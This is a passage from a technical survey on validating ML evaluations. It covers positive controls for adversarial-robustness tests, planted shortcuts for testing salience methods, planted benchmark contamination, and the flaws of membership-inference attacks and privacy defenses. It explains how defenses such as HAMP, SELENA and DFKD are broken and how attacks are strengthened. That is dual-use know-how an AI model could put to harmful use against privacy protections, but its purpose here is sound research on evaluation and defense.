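They chose most of these defenses because earlier work had already shown that the original tests were wrong, so the table doesn't show how common such faults are. For comparison, they ran sound attacks on an undefended network and a PGD-trained one, and no indicator signalled a fault. This is some evidence that the indicators rarely raise false alarms, but it comes from only two models.

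These checks are still needed with a better attack. AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, left a model protected by defensive distillation with 99% accuracy when the attack used the standard loss and 0% when it used another. An evaluation with only the standard loss would have used a stronger attack than the original evaluation but produced a worse estimate. The indicators did detect the fault.

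The indicators also signalled faults in the evaluations of six more recent defenses. AutoPGD left these with 47% to 90% accuracy, and its unlimited version failed on two to ten of the ten images tried. Pintor and colleagues conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable, which may go too far. An unlimited attack can get stuck among images that the limited attack would never reach. In the ballot study, for example, the unlimited attack failed on one network, yet small changes rarely fooled that network even after the researchers repaired the attack. A failed unlimited attack is a good reason to repair the attack and retest, but it doesn't show that the old score was wrong.

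Even if no indicator signals a fault, a different attack may still do better. Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which finds known kinds of bugs but can't show that none remain. A smooth attack also reveals little about how robust a model is. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026), a small study of clothing images, found that the loss rose in much the same way during PGD on adversarially trained models with very different robust accuracies.

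### Planting an adversarial example

An attack with no limit on perturbation size has to succeed, but its search is much easier than the one researchers care about. A better control would use the defense's real $\epsilon$ and guarantee that an adversarial example exists within it. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) builds such a control from the defended model.

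Their *binarization test* depends on the structure of most image classifiers. All the layers except the last turn the image into a list of numbers called features, and the last layer, the *readout*, turns the features into an answer. The test keeps the feature layers $\phi$, where a defense is likely to interfere with the gradient, and replaces the readout. For each test image $x_c$, it works as follows:

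1. Pick 999 random images that differ from $x_c$ by less than $\epsilon$, and one image $x_b$ that differs by exactly $\epsilon$.
2. Compute the features of all these images and of $x_c$.
3. Train a new readout $g$ that answers 0 for $x_c$ and the 999 nearby images and 1 for $x_b$. If no readout gets all of them right, skip this image.
4. Run the defense's original attack on the new two-class model, starting from $x_c$.
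5. Run a random search on the same model with roughly as many tries.

The new model is $h(x) = g(\phi(x))$, and by construction

$$h(x_c) = 0,\qquad h(x_b) = 1,\qquad \|x_b - x_c\|_\infty = \epsilon$$

so $x_b$ is an adversarial example for $x_c$. The attack succeeds if it finds $x_b$ or any other permitted image that gets the answer 1. Its score is the share of test images on which it succeeds, and it needs at least 0.95 to pass. Zimmermann and colleagues also rescale the new readout so that its outputs cover the same range as the original's. Very large outputs can make gradients vanish, as they did in the ballot study, and the test shouldn't accidentally repair that fault.

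The random search is a negative control within the positive one. If random guesses find the planted example nearly as often as the attack does, the test is too easy and passing it means little. Researchers can make the test harder by adding more nearby images that must get the answer 0, or by setting the readout so that only images very close to $x_b$ get the answer 1. Zimmermann and colleagues compared three attacks on one defense while gradually making the test harder. The two weaker attacks, which had reduced the defense's accuracy to 32.32% and 8.16%, found fewer of the planted examples as the difficulty rose. The strongest, which had reduced it to 0.71%, kept finding all of them.

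A test can also be too hard for even a strong attack to pass. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds. These repeated attempts give a weak attack many chances to pass, so the comparison with random search matters more than the score alone.

Some defenses include a detector that rejects suspicious images. For these defenses, the detector must accept the planted example. But the detector may reject hardly anything in the new two-class task, so an attack that ignores the detector could still pass. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore require the attack to pass a second version of the test as well, in which the detector's decisions are reversed and the attack has to find an image the detector would normally reject.

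### What the planted examples exposed

Zimmermann and colleagues tested the original evaluations of 13 peer-reviewed defenses on 512 images each, and 11 failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defenses, so 11 of 13 isn't an estimate of how often published evaluations fail. The other two are stronger evidence that the test works, because a low score led the researchers to errors they didn't already know about.

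One was a defense by Sarkar and colleagues with a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%. Its original attack scored 0.04, missing the planted example on 96% of images. The evaluation code mishandled *batch normalization*, which rescales the numbers inside a network using their average and spread. During training, the network calculates these from the current batch of images. In use, it should keep them fixed, but the evaluation code let them keep changing, so the model changed while the attack was running. Zimmermann and colleagues froze the average and spread and increased the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75. The attack then scored 1.0, and robust accuracy fell to 1% or less.

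The other was a detector by Yang and colleagues, with a reported robust accuracy of 99%. The original attack targeted the classifier but not the detector, and it scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the reversed one. A new attack that targeted both scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy to below 12%.

Two flawed evaluations passed the binarization test. In the evaluation of a defense by Sen and colleagues, the attack pushed images away from the model's own answer instead of the true label. When the model was already wrong, the attack could correct the mistake. The test can't detect this error because its two-class model always classifies the original image correctly, so the model's answer and the true label are the same. Kurakin and colleagues also kept the true label out of the attack, to prevent label leaking, so a fix for one artifact can introduce another. A tester can at least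 keep these corrections from raising the score by counting every image that the model gets wrong before the attack as a failure.

The second flawed evaluation, of a defense by Zhang and Wang, passed because the test was too easy. Random search found the planted examples more than 75% of the time, even after Zimmermann and colleagues increased the number of nearby images to 9,999. They suspect that the test would need many more images to be hard enough.

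They also ran the test on stronger attacks that had broken the 13 defenses, and four of these failed it. Two were standard attacks that nobody had adapted to the defense. The designers of the third had written that it could be improved. The fourth targeted a "honeypot" defense, which plants adversarial examples in a model as bait for attackers. This attack's imperfect score suggests that a better one exists.

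The broken defenses' low robust accuracy is still valid despite these four results, because the adversarial examples an attack finds are real whatever it scores on the test. An ordinary vulnerable model may have many adversarial examples near each image, while the test may leave only a tiny region to find. A low score matters when the attack fails against the real defense, because the failure may then be due more to a weak attack than to a strong defense.

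Passing the test is therefore necessary for a convincing robustness claim but not sufficient. A good score shows that an attack can find a randomly planted example through the defense's feature layers. The real model's adversarial examples may be harder to find, and the researchers may have made a mistake that the test doesn't reproduce. The test also needs changes for models without an ordinary readout, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers, and Zimmermann and colleagues say this may be impossible for some designs.

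### What a failed search is worth

The same reasoning applies to searches for other things. Suppose a search finds what it is looking for with probability $p$ if it is there, and gives a false alarm with probability $f$ if it isn't. When the search finds nothing, the odds that the thing is there should change by a factor of

$$\frac{1-p}{1-f}$$

An attack on an image classifier gives no false alarms if the tester checks the label, so $f = 0$. If real adversarial examples were as hard to find as planted ones, a failure by the attack that scored 0.04 would multiply the odds by 0.96, which is almost no change, while a failure by an attack that scored 0.99 would multiply them by 0.01. A positive control estimates $p$ only for targets that resemble the planted ones.

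### Planted shortcuts

Developers often look for shortcuts with *salience methods*, which score each word of an input by how much it contributed to the model's answer. If "dull" and "lifeless" score highest in a film review, the model may be relying on relevant words rather than a shortcut. But different methods often give conflicting scores, and nobody can tell which method is right without knowing which words the model used.

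In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021), researchers at Google planted shortcuts in text datasets to test whether they would be found. For one shortcut, they made up two words and inserted both into some film reviews. They labelled a review negative if the first word came before the second, and positive if the order was reversed. They also put just one of the words into some other reviews without changing the label, so that neither word was informative on its own. Filippova and Ebert (2022), in a summary with the same title, give an example in which "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie" counts as negative.

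The researchers then checked that the model had learned the shortcut. On test reviews whose labels depended only on the order of the made-up words, models trained on the altered data were almost always right. Models trained on the original data scored 50%, so nothing else in those reviews revealed the label. Both kinds of model did about equally well on ordinary reviews, so an ordinary test would not have exposed the shortcut.

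A good salience method should rank both made-up words at the top. *Precision* is the share of the top two places that these words fill. For BERT, the simplest method, which scores each word by the length of its gradient, reached 1.00. LIME, which deletes random words and measures how the answer changes, reached 0.78. Integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank input, reached 0.71, and multiplying the gradient by the input reached 0.31.

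The ranking was different for an LSTM, an older type of language network. Gradient length scored 0.51 on the same shortcut, and gradient times input scored 0.92. A method that did well on a simple shortcut could also do poorly on a harder one. When a single word gave away the label, gradient times input had perfect precision on the LSTM, but its precision fell to 0.35 on long reviews where the label depended on two words appearing together.

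Small choices within a method also mattered. Averaging the numbers in each word's gradient, instead of taking its length, cut precision on BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why another group, which had used the average, found planted words only 12% to 13% of the time. A developer who used the average and saw nothing suspicious would have had very little evidence that the model was free of shortcuts.

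All the planted shortcuts consisted of particular words, and each result comes from a single training run. High precision on them doesn't show that a method could expose a rule like the one McCoy and colleagues found, where the model answers "yes" if two sentences share their words. That rule doesn't depend on any particular word, so a list of important words may not reveal it. Filippova and Ebert recommend repeating the procedure for shortcuts of that kind.

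### Planted test items

A developer who searches a model's training data for benchmark questions and finds none may still have missed some. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) notes that detection can establish that something is wrong, but "it cannot establish that nothing is". The value of a clean result depends on whether the detector finds contamination that researchers have planted.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained language models on text into which they had inserted benchmark questions, each a randomly chosen 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They first removed 7,540 documents that already matched the inserted material, so that questions assigned zero copies would be absent from the training text. They then tried several detectors on a model with 8 billion parameters. The table gives the detectors' AUC on questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. An AUC of 0.5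 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well the model predicts the text on average | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| How well it predicts the hardest words, adjusted for its uncertainty | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

If these detectors found nothing in a similar model, that would be good evidence against 64 copies of a question in its training data, but almost none against a single copy. Even one copy was enough to raise accuracy on three of the benchmarks in models trained on a smaller body of text.

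In *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026), a positive control changed how informative the other results were. Braun trained a probe on a model's internal activity to distinguish benchmark questions the model had seen from similar ones it hadn't. The probe found nothing in four comparisons of a model's training text with held-out text from the same collection. Braun reads this as a sign that the method doesn't produce false alarms.

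Braun then tested the probe on two models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated with a random part of PIQA, a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning. One had seen the questions 7 times and the other 50 times. At first, one of the four tests on these models gave a significant result, with a p-value of 0.0075. But that result was for the model with 7 copies, and the model with 50 should have given a stronger signal. When Braun allowed for the random variation in his correction for differences between the texts, the p-value rose to 0.0745, so the probe had failed to find contamination at either level.

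After that failure, the four earlier results are only weak evidence against contamination, because a detector that never finds anything would also have produced them. They are still some evidence that the detector doesn't raise false alarms.

Developers could plant questions on purpose during ordinary training. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose this as a way to correct inflated scores. Because the developer knows which questions she planted, she can work out how a detector's output relates to the probability $p_i$ that the model has seen question $i$. Ten planted questions were enough for a simple detector. She can then give less weight to questions the model has probably seen:

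$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{\sum_i (1-p_i)\, y_i}{\sum_i (1-p_i)}$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if the model answered question $i$ correctly and 0 if it didn't, and $\hat{\mu}$ is the corrected accuracy.

The researchers simulated MMLU tests in which the model had seen 30% of the questions. When it had seen 64 or 256 copies of each, the uncorrected score was typically off by 13.1 points. Giving the leaked questions less weight reduced the error to 6.4 points, and also estimating whether the model would have answered correctly anyway reduced it to 1.8. With one copy of each, the uncorrected error was 1.8 points and the corrections made little difference. Both corrections worked less well when the leaked questions were the hard ones, because giving hard questions less weight makes the test easier. In that case, the weighted score was off by 22.3 points, compared with 29.2 without correction.

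These experiments planted exact copies, so they show little about whether a search would find reworded questions, which Xiao and Cheng's paraphrase method missed. To test that, a developer has to plant reworded questions.

Benchmark publishers can also plant signals that help detect whether a model was trained on the benchmark. *DyePack* (2025) adds questions containing trigger phrases, with randomly chosen answers that a model trained on the benchmark will learn to give. A model that has never seen the questions can match those answers only by luck, so the designers can calculate the chance of a false accusation. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) instead adds a hidden statistical pattern to the wording of the questions. The researchers tested this with both positive and negative controls. The evidence became stronger as they put more copies of the benchmark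 into training, and with no copies the p-value was about 0.5, as it should be.

Developers often support a high test accuracy by reporting that they searched for leaked questions or signs of a shortcut and found none. Like robust accuracy, this claim depends on a search that found nothing, so it also needs a positive control.

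## Membership inference, where attacks are overrated and defenses are too

*Membership inference* is the task of telling whether a given item was in a model's training data. Researchers can use it to find benchmark questions in a training set, but they developed it mainly to study privacy. If a hospital trains a model on patients with a rare disease, anyone who can tell that a person's record was in the training data learns that the person has the disease. An *attack* is a method for guessing membership, and a *defense* is a way of training or running a model that is meant to make such guesses fail. Researchers have overestimated many attacks because the test was too easy, and many defenses because the attack used to test them was weak or because an average hid the worst leaks.

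### How researchers score an attack

An attack gives each item $x$ a score $s(x)$ and guesses "member" if the score is above a threshold $t$. The simplest score is how well the model predicts the item, since models usually do better on data they trained on. Researchers run the attack on known members and known non-members and measure the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR):

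$$\text{TPR}(t) = \Pr[s(x) > t \mid x \text{ is a member}],\qquad \text{FPR}(t) = \Pr[s(x) > t \mid x \text{ is not a member}]$$

The AUC is the probability that an attack scores a random member higher than a random non-member. Because it averages over all thresholds, it can hide a serious leak. Suppose an attack recognizes 5% of the members with certainty and guesses on everything else. Its AUC is 0.525, but with a threshold that allows 0.1% false positives, it finds about 5.1% of the members, while guessing alone would find 0.1%. Researchers therefore often also report the true positive rate at a low false positive rate.

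If members and non-members come from the same distribution, a method that never uses the model can only guess. Any score it computes from the item alone has the same distribution in both groups, so its true and false positive rates are equal at every threshold and its AUC is 0.5. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the distributions differ. If every training document, and no other, began with the same phrase, anyone could pick out the members without the model.

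### Beating the attacks without the model

With a small model, a researcher can split the data at random before training. Outsiders can't do that with a large model that a company has already trained, so they collect likely members and likely non-members afterwards. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tested *blind* methods, which ignore the model, on eight such datasets. On all eight, a blind method beat the best reported attack.

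| Dataset | Members and non-members | Measure | Best reported attack | Blind method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Wikipedia event pages from before 2017 and from 2023 on | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | Books that GPT-3 had memorized and books from 2023 on | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | Wikipedia text from before March 2020 and from after August 2023 | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
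| Temporal arXiv | Scientific preprints from before July 2020 and from August 2020 | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all against one month | Preprints from before March 2023 and from that month | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month against one month | Preprints from February 2023 and from March 2023 | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI | Pictures with mostly English captions and pictures with captions translated into English | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |
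| Gutenberg | Old books that joined an online library before and after February 2019 | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |

For WikiMIA, Das and colleagues first extracted every date from a passage and guessed "member" if the latest was before 2023. This rule found 52.3% of the members, more than the best attack did. They then trained a bag-of-words classifier, which considers only the words a text contains, on 80% of the passages, and it found 94.7% of the members in the rest. The classifier learned from labelled examples, which some of the attacks did not have, so that comparison wasn't quite even, but the date rule needed no training.

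In six of the datasets, the non-members are newer than the members. Narrowing the gap to a month helps, but preprints from March 2023 were still about 25 times more likely than those from February to mention GPT-4, which came out in March, or to contain a code from the template of a conference with a March deadline. Das and colleagues rebuilt the one-month dataset because it isn't public, so the blind method's 2.7% against the attack's 2.5% doesn't show that the blind method is better. Both results are above the 1% that guessing would give, so even a one-month gap leaves a detectable difference.

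The groups also differ when the original collection process is copied imperfectly. The Gutenberg books all first appeared between 1850 and 1910, but the library at some point changed the preface it adds to each book, and links that once ended in ".htm" now end in ".html". Even when Das and colleagues used only the text of the books, their method found 16.6% of the members at a 1% false positive rate.

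LAION-MI's designers filtered the data until members and non-members were hard to tell apart on average. But they had machine-translated the non-members' captions, and the translation program couldn't produce certain characters, such as a non-breaking space, which appears in 0.3% of the members' captions and in none of the non-members'. Das and colleagues combined many rare strings of this kind to identify 8.9% of the members.

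In *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) found strong differences between members and non-members in six datasets that more than ten papers had used, including data from their own earlier work. Das and colleagues conclude that evaluations on such datasets provide no information about whether a model leaks membership. An attack that scores below a blind method may still detect some real signal, but its score can't show how much.

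### Defenses that look private on average

In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) re-tested five privacy defenses on the CIFAR-10 photographs. They randomly chose which test items each model trained on. This avoided the problem with WikiMIA, but they found the usual evaluations misleading for other reasons.

One problem was that defenses were tested against weak attacks. A defense called HAMP replaces a model's confidence scores with random numbers in the same rank order. A leading attack, LiRA, trains extra models with and without an item and checks which group's confidence on that item is closer to the real model's. Against HAMP, it found 2.1% of the members at a 0.1% false positive rate. Aerni and colleagues found almost three times as many by giving the model 18 shifted or mirrored copies of each image and recording which ones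 it classified correctly. As with the digit classifier that rounded its output, the defense hid the signal that the attack used but did not remove the weakness.

Averages concealed even more. Aerni and colleagues describe an absurd defense that outputs 1 if one particular person's record was in the training data and 0 if it wasn't, and reveals nothing about anyone else. That person has no privacy at all, but on a dataset $D$ the usual evaluation gives

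$$\text{TPR} \le \text{FPR} + \frac{1}{|D|}$$

With 50,000 records, the leak adds at most 0.002 percentage points.

Real leaks are also uneven across images. Aerni and colleagues trained 20,000 undefended models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and measured LiRA's success on every image separately. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA detected 4% of members on average, but it detected the most exposed image in 99.9% of the models trained on it. The most exposed images were mislabelled, ambiguous or odd, such as a boat on land.

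Training thousands of models for every defense would take too much compute, so Aerni and colleagues trained 64 per defense and planted *canaries*, items that should be about as vulnerable as the most vulnerable real ones. Most of the canaries were photographs with wrong labels, because a good model will usually give the wrong label only if it has memorized the photograph. The table shows true positive rates at a 0.1% false positive rate.

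| Training method | How it works | Accuracy | LiRA, ordinary images | Adapted attack, canaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | | 94.5% | 13.4% | 100% |
| HAMP | Randomizes the model's confidence | 88.3% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | Keeps the training loss from falling too low | 88.9% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SELENA | Trains a final model on the answers of models that had not seen the item | 93.1% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
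| Self-supervised learning (SimCLR) | Learns most of what it knows from unlabelled images | 88.2% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| DFKD | Trains a final model on synthetic images only | 92.4% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| DP-SGD, tuned for accuracy | Limits each example's influence and adds noise | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |

For RelaxLoss, SELENA and DFKD, the attack is LiRA in both columns, so the whole increase comes from testing more exposed items. DFKD looked like the most private of the five defenses on ordinary images but was the second worst on canaries. Some earlier researchers argued that methods like it protect privacy because the synthetic images don't look like the real ones.

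SELENA failed because of near-copies in the training data. The final model learns about each photograph from models that never trained on it, but those models may have trained on a similar photograph with the wrong label. Mislabelled canaries alone gave a true positive rate of 13.8%, and adding duplicates raised it to 52.7%. SELENA's designers had considered such pairs unlikely in practice, but Aerni and colleagues found a few similar ones in CIFAR-10.

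The figures for ordinary images may be accurate as averages, but they do not help someone with an unusual record. The canary figures are closer to what that person needs to know, but they are estimates. Aerni and colleagues compared canaries with the most exposed real image only for undefended models.

Aerni and colleagues also criticize the usual comparison with *differential privacy*, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one item can affect the trained model. DP-SGD, the standard method for achieving it, usually lowers accuracy, and none of the five defenses' evaluations had used a version with more than 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Aerni and colleagues gave up on a meaningful guarantee and tuned DP-SGD for accuracy instead. At 88.3% accuracy, it exposed 2.7% of the canaries, about a tenth of HAMP's figure at the same accuracy. Just below 92%, however, it exposed 63.2%, more than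 SELENA. The DP-SGD figures come from LiRA, so a better attack might raise them too.

Tests of unlearning have the same weakness. In *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) found that researchers usually attack randomly chosen items that a model should have forgotten and report an average. Their own attack targeted vulnerable items one by one. After one unlearning method had supposedly removed selected short sequences from a language model, the attack recognized up to 54% of them at a 1% false positive rate.

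### Which check catches which error

Aerni and colleagues chose at random which of the tested photographs each model was trained on, so a blind classifier would have scored at chance. A blind classifier doesn't use the attack, so its score would have been the same whether the attack was strong or weak. That score would have confirmed that the test was fair, but it could not have been used to show that 2.1% was too low for HAMP.

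A stronger attack on WikiMIA could have made the evaluation more misleading. An attack scores higher the better it separates old pages from new ones, and a higher score would have looked like progress. Focusing on the passages that were easiest to identify wouldn't have helped either, because those could simply be the most obviously old ones.

Canaries come closest to catching both errors. The researcher chooses at random which ones to plant in the training data, so members and non-members are comparable, and she also has vulnerable items to look for. Meeus and colleagues recommend planted random sequences as one way to test attacks on language models. But an attack that finds planted sequences could still owe its WikiMIA score to differences in date between members and non-members, and outsiders can't plant canaries in a model a company has already trained.

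### Fairer datasets and stronger attacks

Das and colleagues recommend testing attacks on models whose training data came from a random split, such as those trained on the Pile, a large text collection. But later processing can make the training and test data differ. Wang and colleagues point out that the developers of some of these models removed duplicates from the training data but not from the test data. If a rare document has two copies, both remain if they are in the test data, but only one remains if they are in the training data. Other researchers then removed test documents that overlapped with the training data, which doesn't correct this difference. On some splits cleaned in this way, Meeus and colleagues' bag-of-words classifier reached an AUC of 0.86.

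Wang and colleagues instead split the data by training order. Developers shuffle the data before training, so for a copy of the model saved partway through, the data already used are members and the data not yet used are non-members from the same distribution. Blind classifiers and six published attacks on Pythia, a family of open language models, all had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.51 on this split.

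The models may have leaked almost nothing, or the attacks may have been too weak. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 language models on random subsets of web text to run LiRA at a larger scale than anyone had before. LiRA's AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 on models trained on each item once. Training one model on half the data twice, instead of all the data once, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. These were not the Pythia models, but the results show that a chance-level score from an attack that uses little compute is poor evidence of privacy.

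Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, matched members and non-members from the same sources by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality. A blind classifier's AUC was within 0.02 of 0.50 on every type of text, and the best of 18 attacks averaged 0.68. Swapping in members chosen without matching changed the attacks' AUCs by up to 0.42. On web pages about mathematics, it raised the simplest attack's AUC by 0.29 and lowered another's by 0.31. A biased dataset can therefore also make an attack look worse than it is, or change which attack looks best.

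When no matched non-members exist, some researchers try to correct for the differences between the members and the non-members they have. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) shows in simulations that, without such a correction, an attack looks stronger than it is. *Shift-aware score transport for privacy auditing without retraining* (2026) describes a method that learns how an item's features relate to its score among the available non-members, then estimates the scores that matched non-members would have. The estimate is good only if the same relationship holds for both groups of non-members.

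### Searching for benchmark questions

Das and colleagues list detecting benchmark contamination among the uses of membership inference, and Meeus and colleagues found that this use motivates much of the recent research. A flawed test of a detector therefore weakens contamination checks too. A detector that did well on WikiMIA may mostly separate old text from new. If it were used to compare an old benchmark with newly written questions, it could flag the benchmark as training data even if the model had seen neither.

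Even in a fair test, benchmark questions may be easier to detect than most text. In Shi and colleagues' study, the more effective attacks had an average AUC of 0.88 on GSM8K questions and 0.57 on web pages about mathematics. Repetition doesn't fully explain the gap, because passages from a general web collection had an AUC of only 0.62 even though they appeared nine times on average in the training data, compared with six for GSM8K questions. The overall average of 0.68 therefore understates how detectable questions like GSM8K's are, though benchmarks in other formats may be harder to detect.

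A contamination check can also combine evidence from a whole benchmark, which Braun says other researchers have done because single items are so hard to detect. If scores are normally distributed and an attack's AUC is just 0.52, the average scores of 5,000 members and 5,000 non-members will differ by about 3.5 standard errors. But slight differences in wording or date between the two groups add up in the same way, so a fair comparison group is even more important when items are combined.

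### Measuring the excess over a blind baseline

*Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (Wahdany, Cresswell and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether a whole table was in the training data of a tabular foundation model. These models read some labelled rows of a table and predict the labels of the others. The researchers couldn't assume that member and non-member tables were alike, so as a blind baseline they ran the same audit on TabPFN-2.5, which had trained on none of the tables, and subtracted its AUC from their results.

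| Audited model | AUC | AUC on the blind model | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAP-RPT-1-OSS | 0.994 | 0.689 | 0.306 |
| TabDPT | 0.695 | 0.611 | 0.084 |
| nanoTabPFN | 0.539 | 0.497 | 0.042 |
| Real-TabPFN-2.5 | 0.542 | 0.560 | −0.018 |

More than half of the audit's apparent success on TabDPT remained when the audit ran on a model that had never seen the tables. TabDPT's excess over that baseline vanished when the audit used a simpler classifier. Subtracting the baseline is only approximate, since a difference between the tables may affect one model and not another, but the excess for SAP-RPT-1-OSS is large enough that this is unlikely to explain it.

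Wahdany and colleagues acknowledge that finding no excess could mean either that a model leaks nothing or that the audit is too weak. They consider a weak audit less likely because theirs succeeded on other models. Their evidence is better for nanoTabPFN, which was originally trained on synthetic tables. When they retrained it on real ones, the AUC rose to 0.92, so the audit can detect leakage in a model of that design. They report no such positive control for Real-TabPFN-2.5, and its AUC was uncertain by about ±0.08, so finding no excess there is only weak evidence that the model doesn't leak its training data.

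## Which research habits carry over and which do not

Besides specialized checks like blind baselines and planted canaries, researchers rely on general habits such as keeping a test set secret, reporting confidence intervals and publishing code. Many of these habits developed for measuring test accuracy, and some do nothing for a robustness test or make it worse.

### Secrecy and openness

A secret test set is the most direct protection against leakage, because nobody can train on items they have never had. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend the *common task framework*, in which an impartial third party holds the test data and everyone else gets the same training data, the same metric and a public leaderboard. But secrecy doesn't remove an illegitimate feature, such as the record of blood pressure drugs, because the secret items have it too. It doesn't remove a shortcut either, and it may help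 hide one, since outsiders can't run a partial-input baseline on items they can't see.

Hiding a defense from the evaluator would weaken a robustness test. An attacker who doesn't know how the defense works has to rely on general-purpose attacks, which often fail even when adversarial examples are plentiful. The 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues therefore follow *Kerckhoffs' principle*, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. The defender may keep a small secret, provided it is easy to replace and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each image qualify, but a fixed random vector added to the model's output doesn't, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

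The two rules are consistent because they apply to different people. The people whose work is being tested should not see the test items in advance, and the testers should know everything about the model.

Releasing code and weights helps other researchers detect all three problems. They can check the code for data leakage, such as filling in missing values before splitting the data. With the weights, they can test the model on data from elsewhere, which may expose a shortcut. They can also build an attack for the specific defense, which may expose gradient masking. Carlini and colleagues report that the team that re-tested the ICLR 2018 defenses spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them.

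Released code also has to run. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) collected 211 papers on defenses with public code and could get the code working for only 46, mostly because of outdated software libraries and missing instructions. Publishing test items along with the code also risks putting them in the training data of later language models.

### More data and longer searches

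Fresh items from the same source expose memorized answers, and items from a different source can expose a shortcut. Neither makes an attack stronger.

A larger sample reduces only the error due to chance. If a defense has a reported robust accuracy of 76% on 1,000 images, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 73% to 79%. On 100,000 images, it runs from 75.7% to 76.3%. If a better attack would bring accuracy down to 20%, both intervals are wrong, though the narrower one looks more convincing. A larger test set also doesn't correct an inflated score if the extra items contain the same cue or the same share of duplicates. Confidence intervals are still worth reporting, especially when a test set is as small as the one with 11 outbreaks of civil war.

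A robustness test usually benefits from a longer search. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps and checking that the attack doesn't improve. On CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with $\epsilon$ at 8 on the 0–255 scale, gradient attacks generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps. Black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries, and some evaluations have needed a million gradient steps.

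Athalye and colleagues recommend combining attacks image by image. Suppose one attack fools the model on images 1 to 30 out of 100, and another fools it on images 21 to 50. Each leaves 70% accuracy on its own, but a real attacker can use whichever works, so robust accuracy is at most 50%.

### Standard protocols

A shared dataset, split and metric make accuracies comparable. Seven of the reviews Kapoor and Narayanan collected reported problems even though researchers used standard datasets, often because each team split the data or scored the results in its own way. A fixed split prevents those mistakes, but everyone who uses it also inherits any duplicates or shortcuts in the dataset.

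Using the same attack on every defense is riskier. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) propose an informal "no-free-lunch" theorem that for any given attack, someone can build a defense that stops it but still isn't robust. AutoAttack's designers had tested it on four of the defenses studied in that paper. It succeeded only partially on two of them, while Tramèr and colleagues' attacks broke both completely. AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to some defenses, such as those that detect and reject adversarial examples.

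A fixed set of attacks is still a useful minimum. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) recounts that AutoAttack's designers re-tested more than 50 models and measured lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 points.

It may be possible to automate adaptive attacks at least in part, though Tramèr and colleagues hold that nobody can. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a program that tunes an attack to each defense, using techniques from earlier adaptive attacks. On 10 of 24 defenses, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the rest it did about as well or better. Tramèr and colleagues needed only well-known techniques for their own attacks, so a search over known techniques might be enough against many defenses, though it could miss a weakness that requires a new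 technique.

The limit on the attacker is a better candidate for standardization. The *AutoAdvExBench* benchmark fixes $\epsilon$ and supplies 1,000 images for each defense, but does not restrict the attack method, running time or number of attempts. The attack should also come after the defense's design is final. Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to evaluating a model on the test data. On that analogy, repairing a defense against one attack and then reporting accuracy against the same attack is like training on the test set.

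### Baselines

Arp and colleagues recommend comparing a new system with simple models and with methods that don't learn at all. This comparison can show that a complicated model is unnecessary, but it won't reliably expose leakage if the simple model gets the same leaked data. In the civil war papers, leakage helped complex models more than logistic regression, so the baseline comparison produced the false conclusion. A baseline that lacks the legitimate signal, such as a hypothesis-only classifier, is a much better check for leakage and shortcuts.

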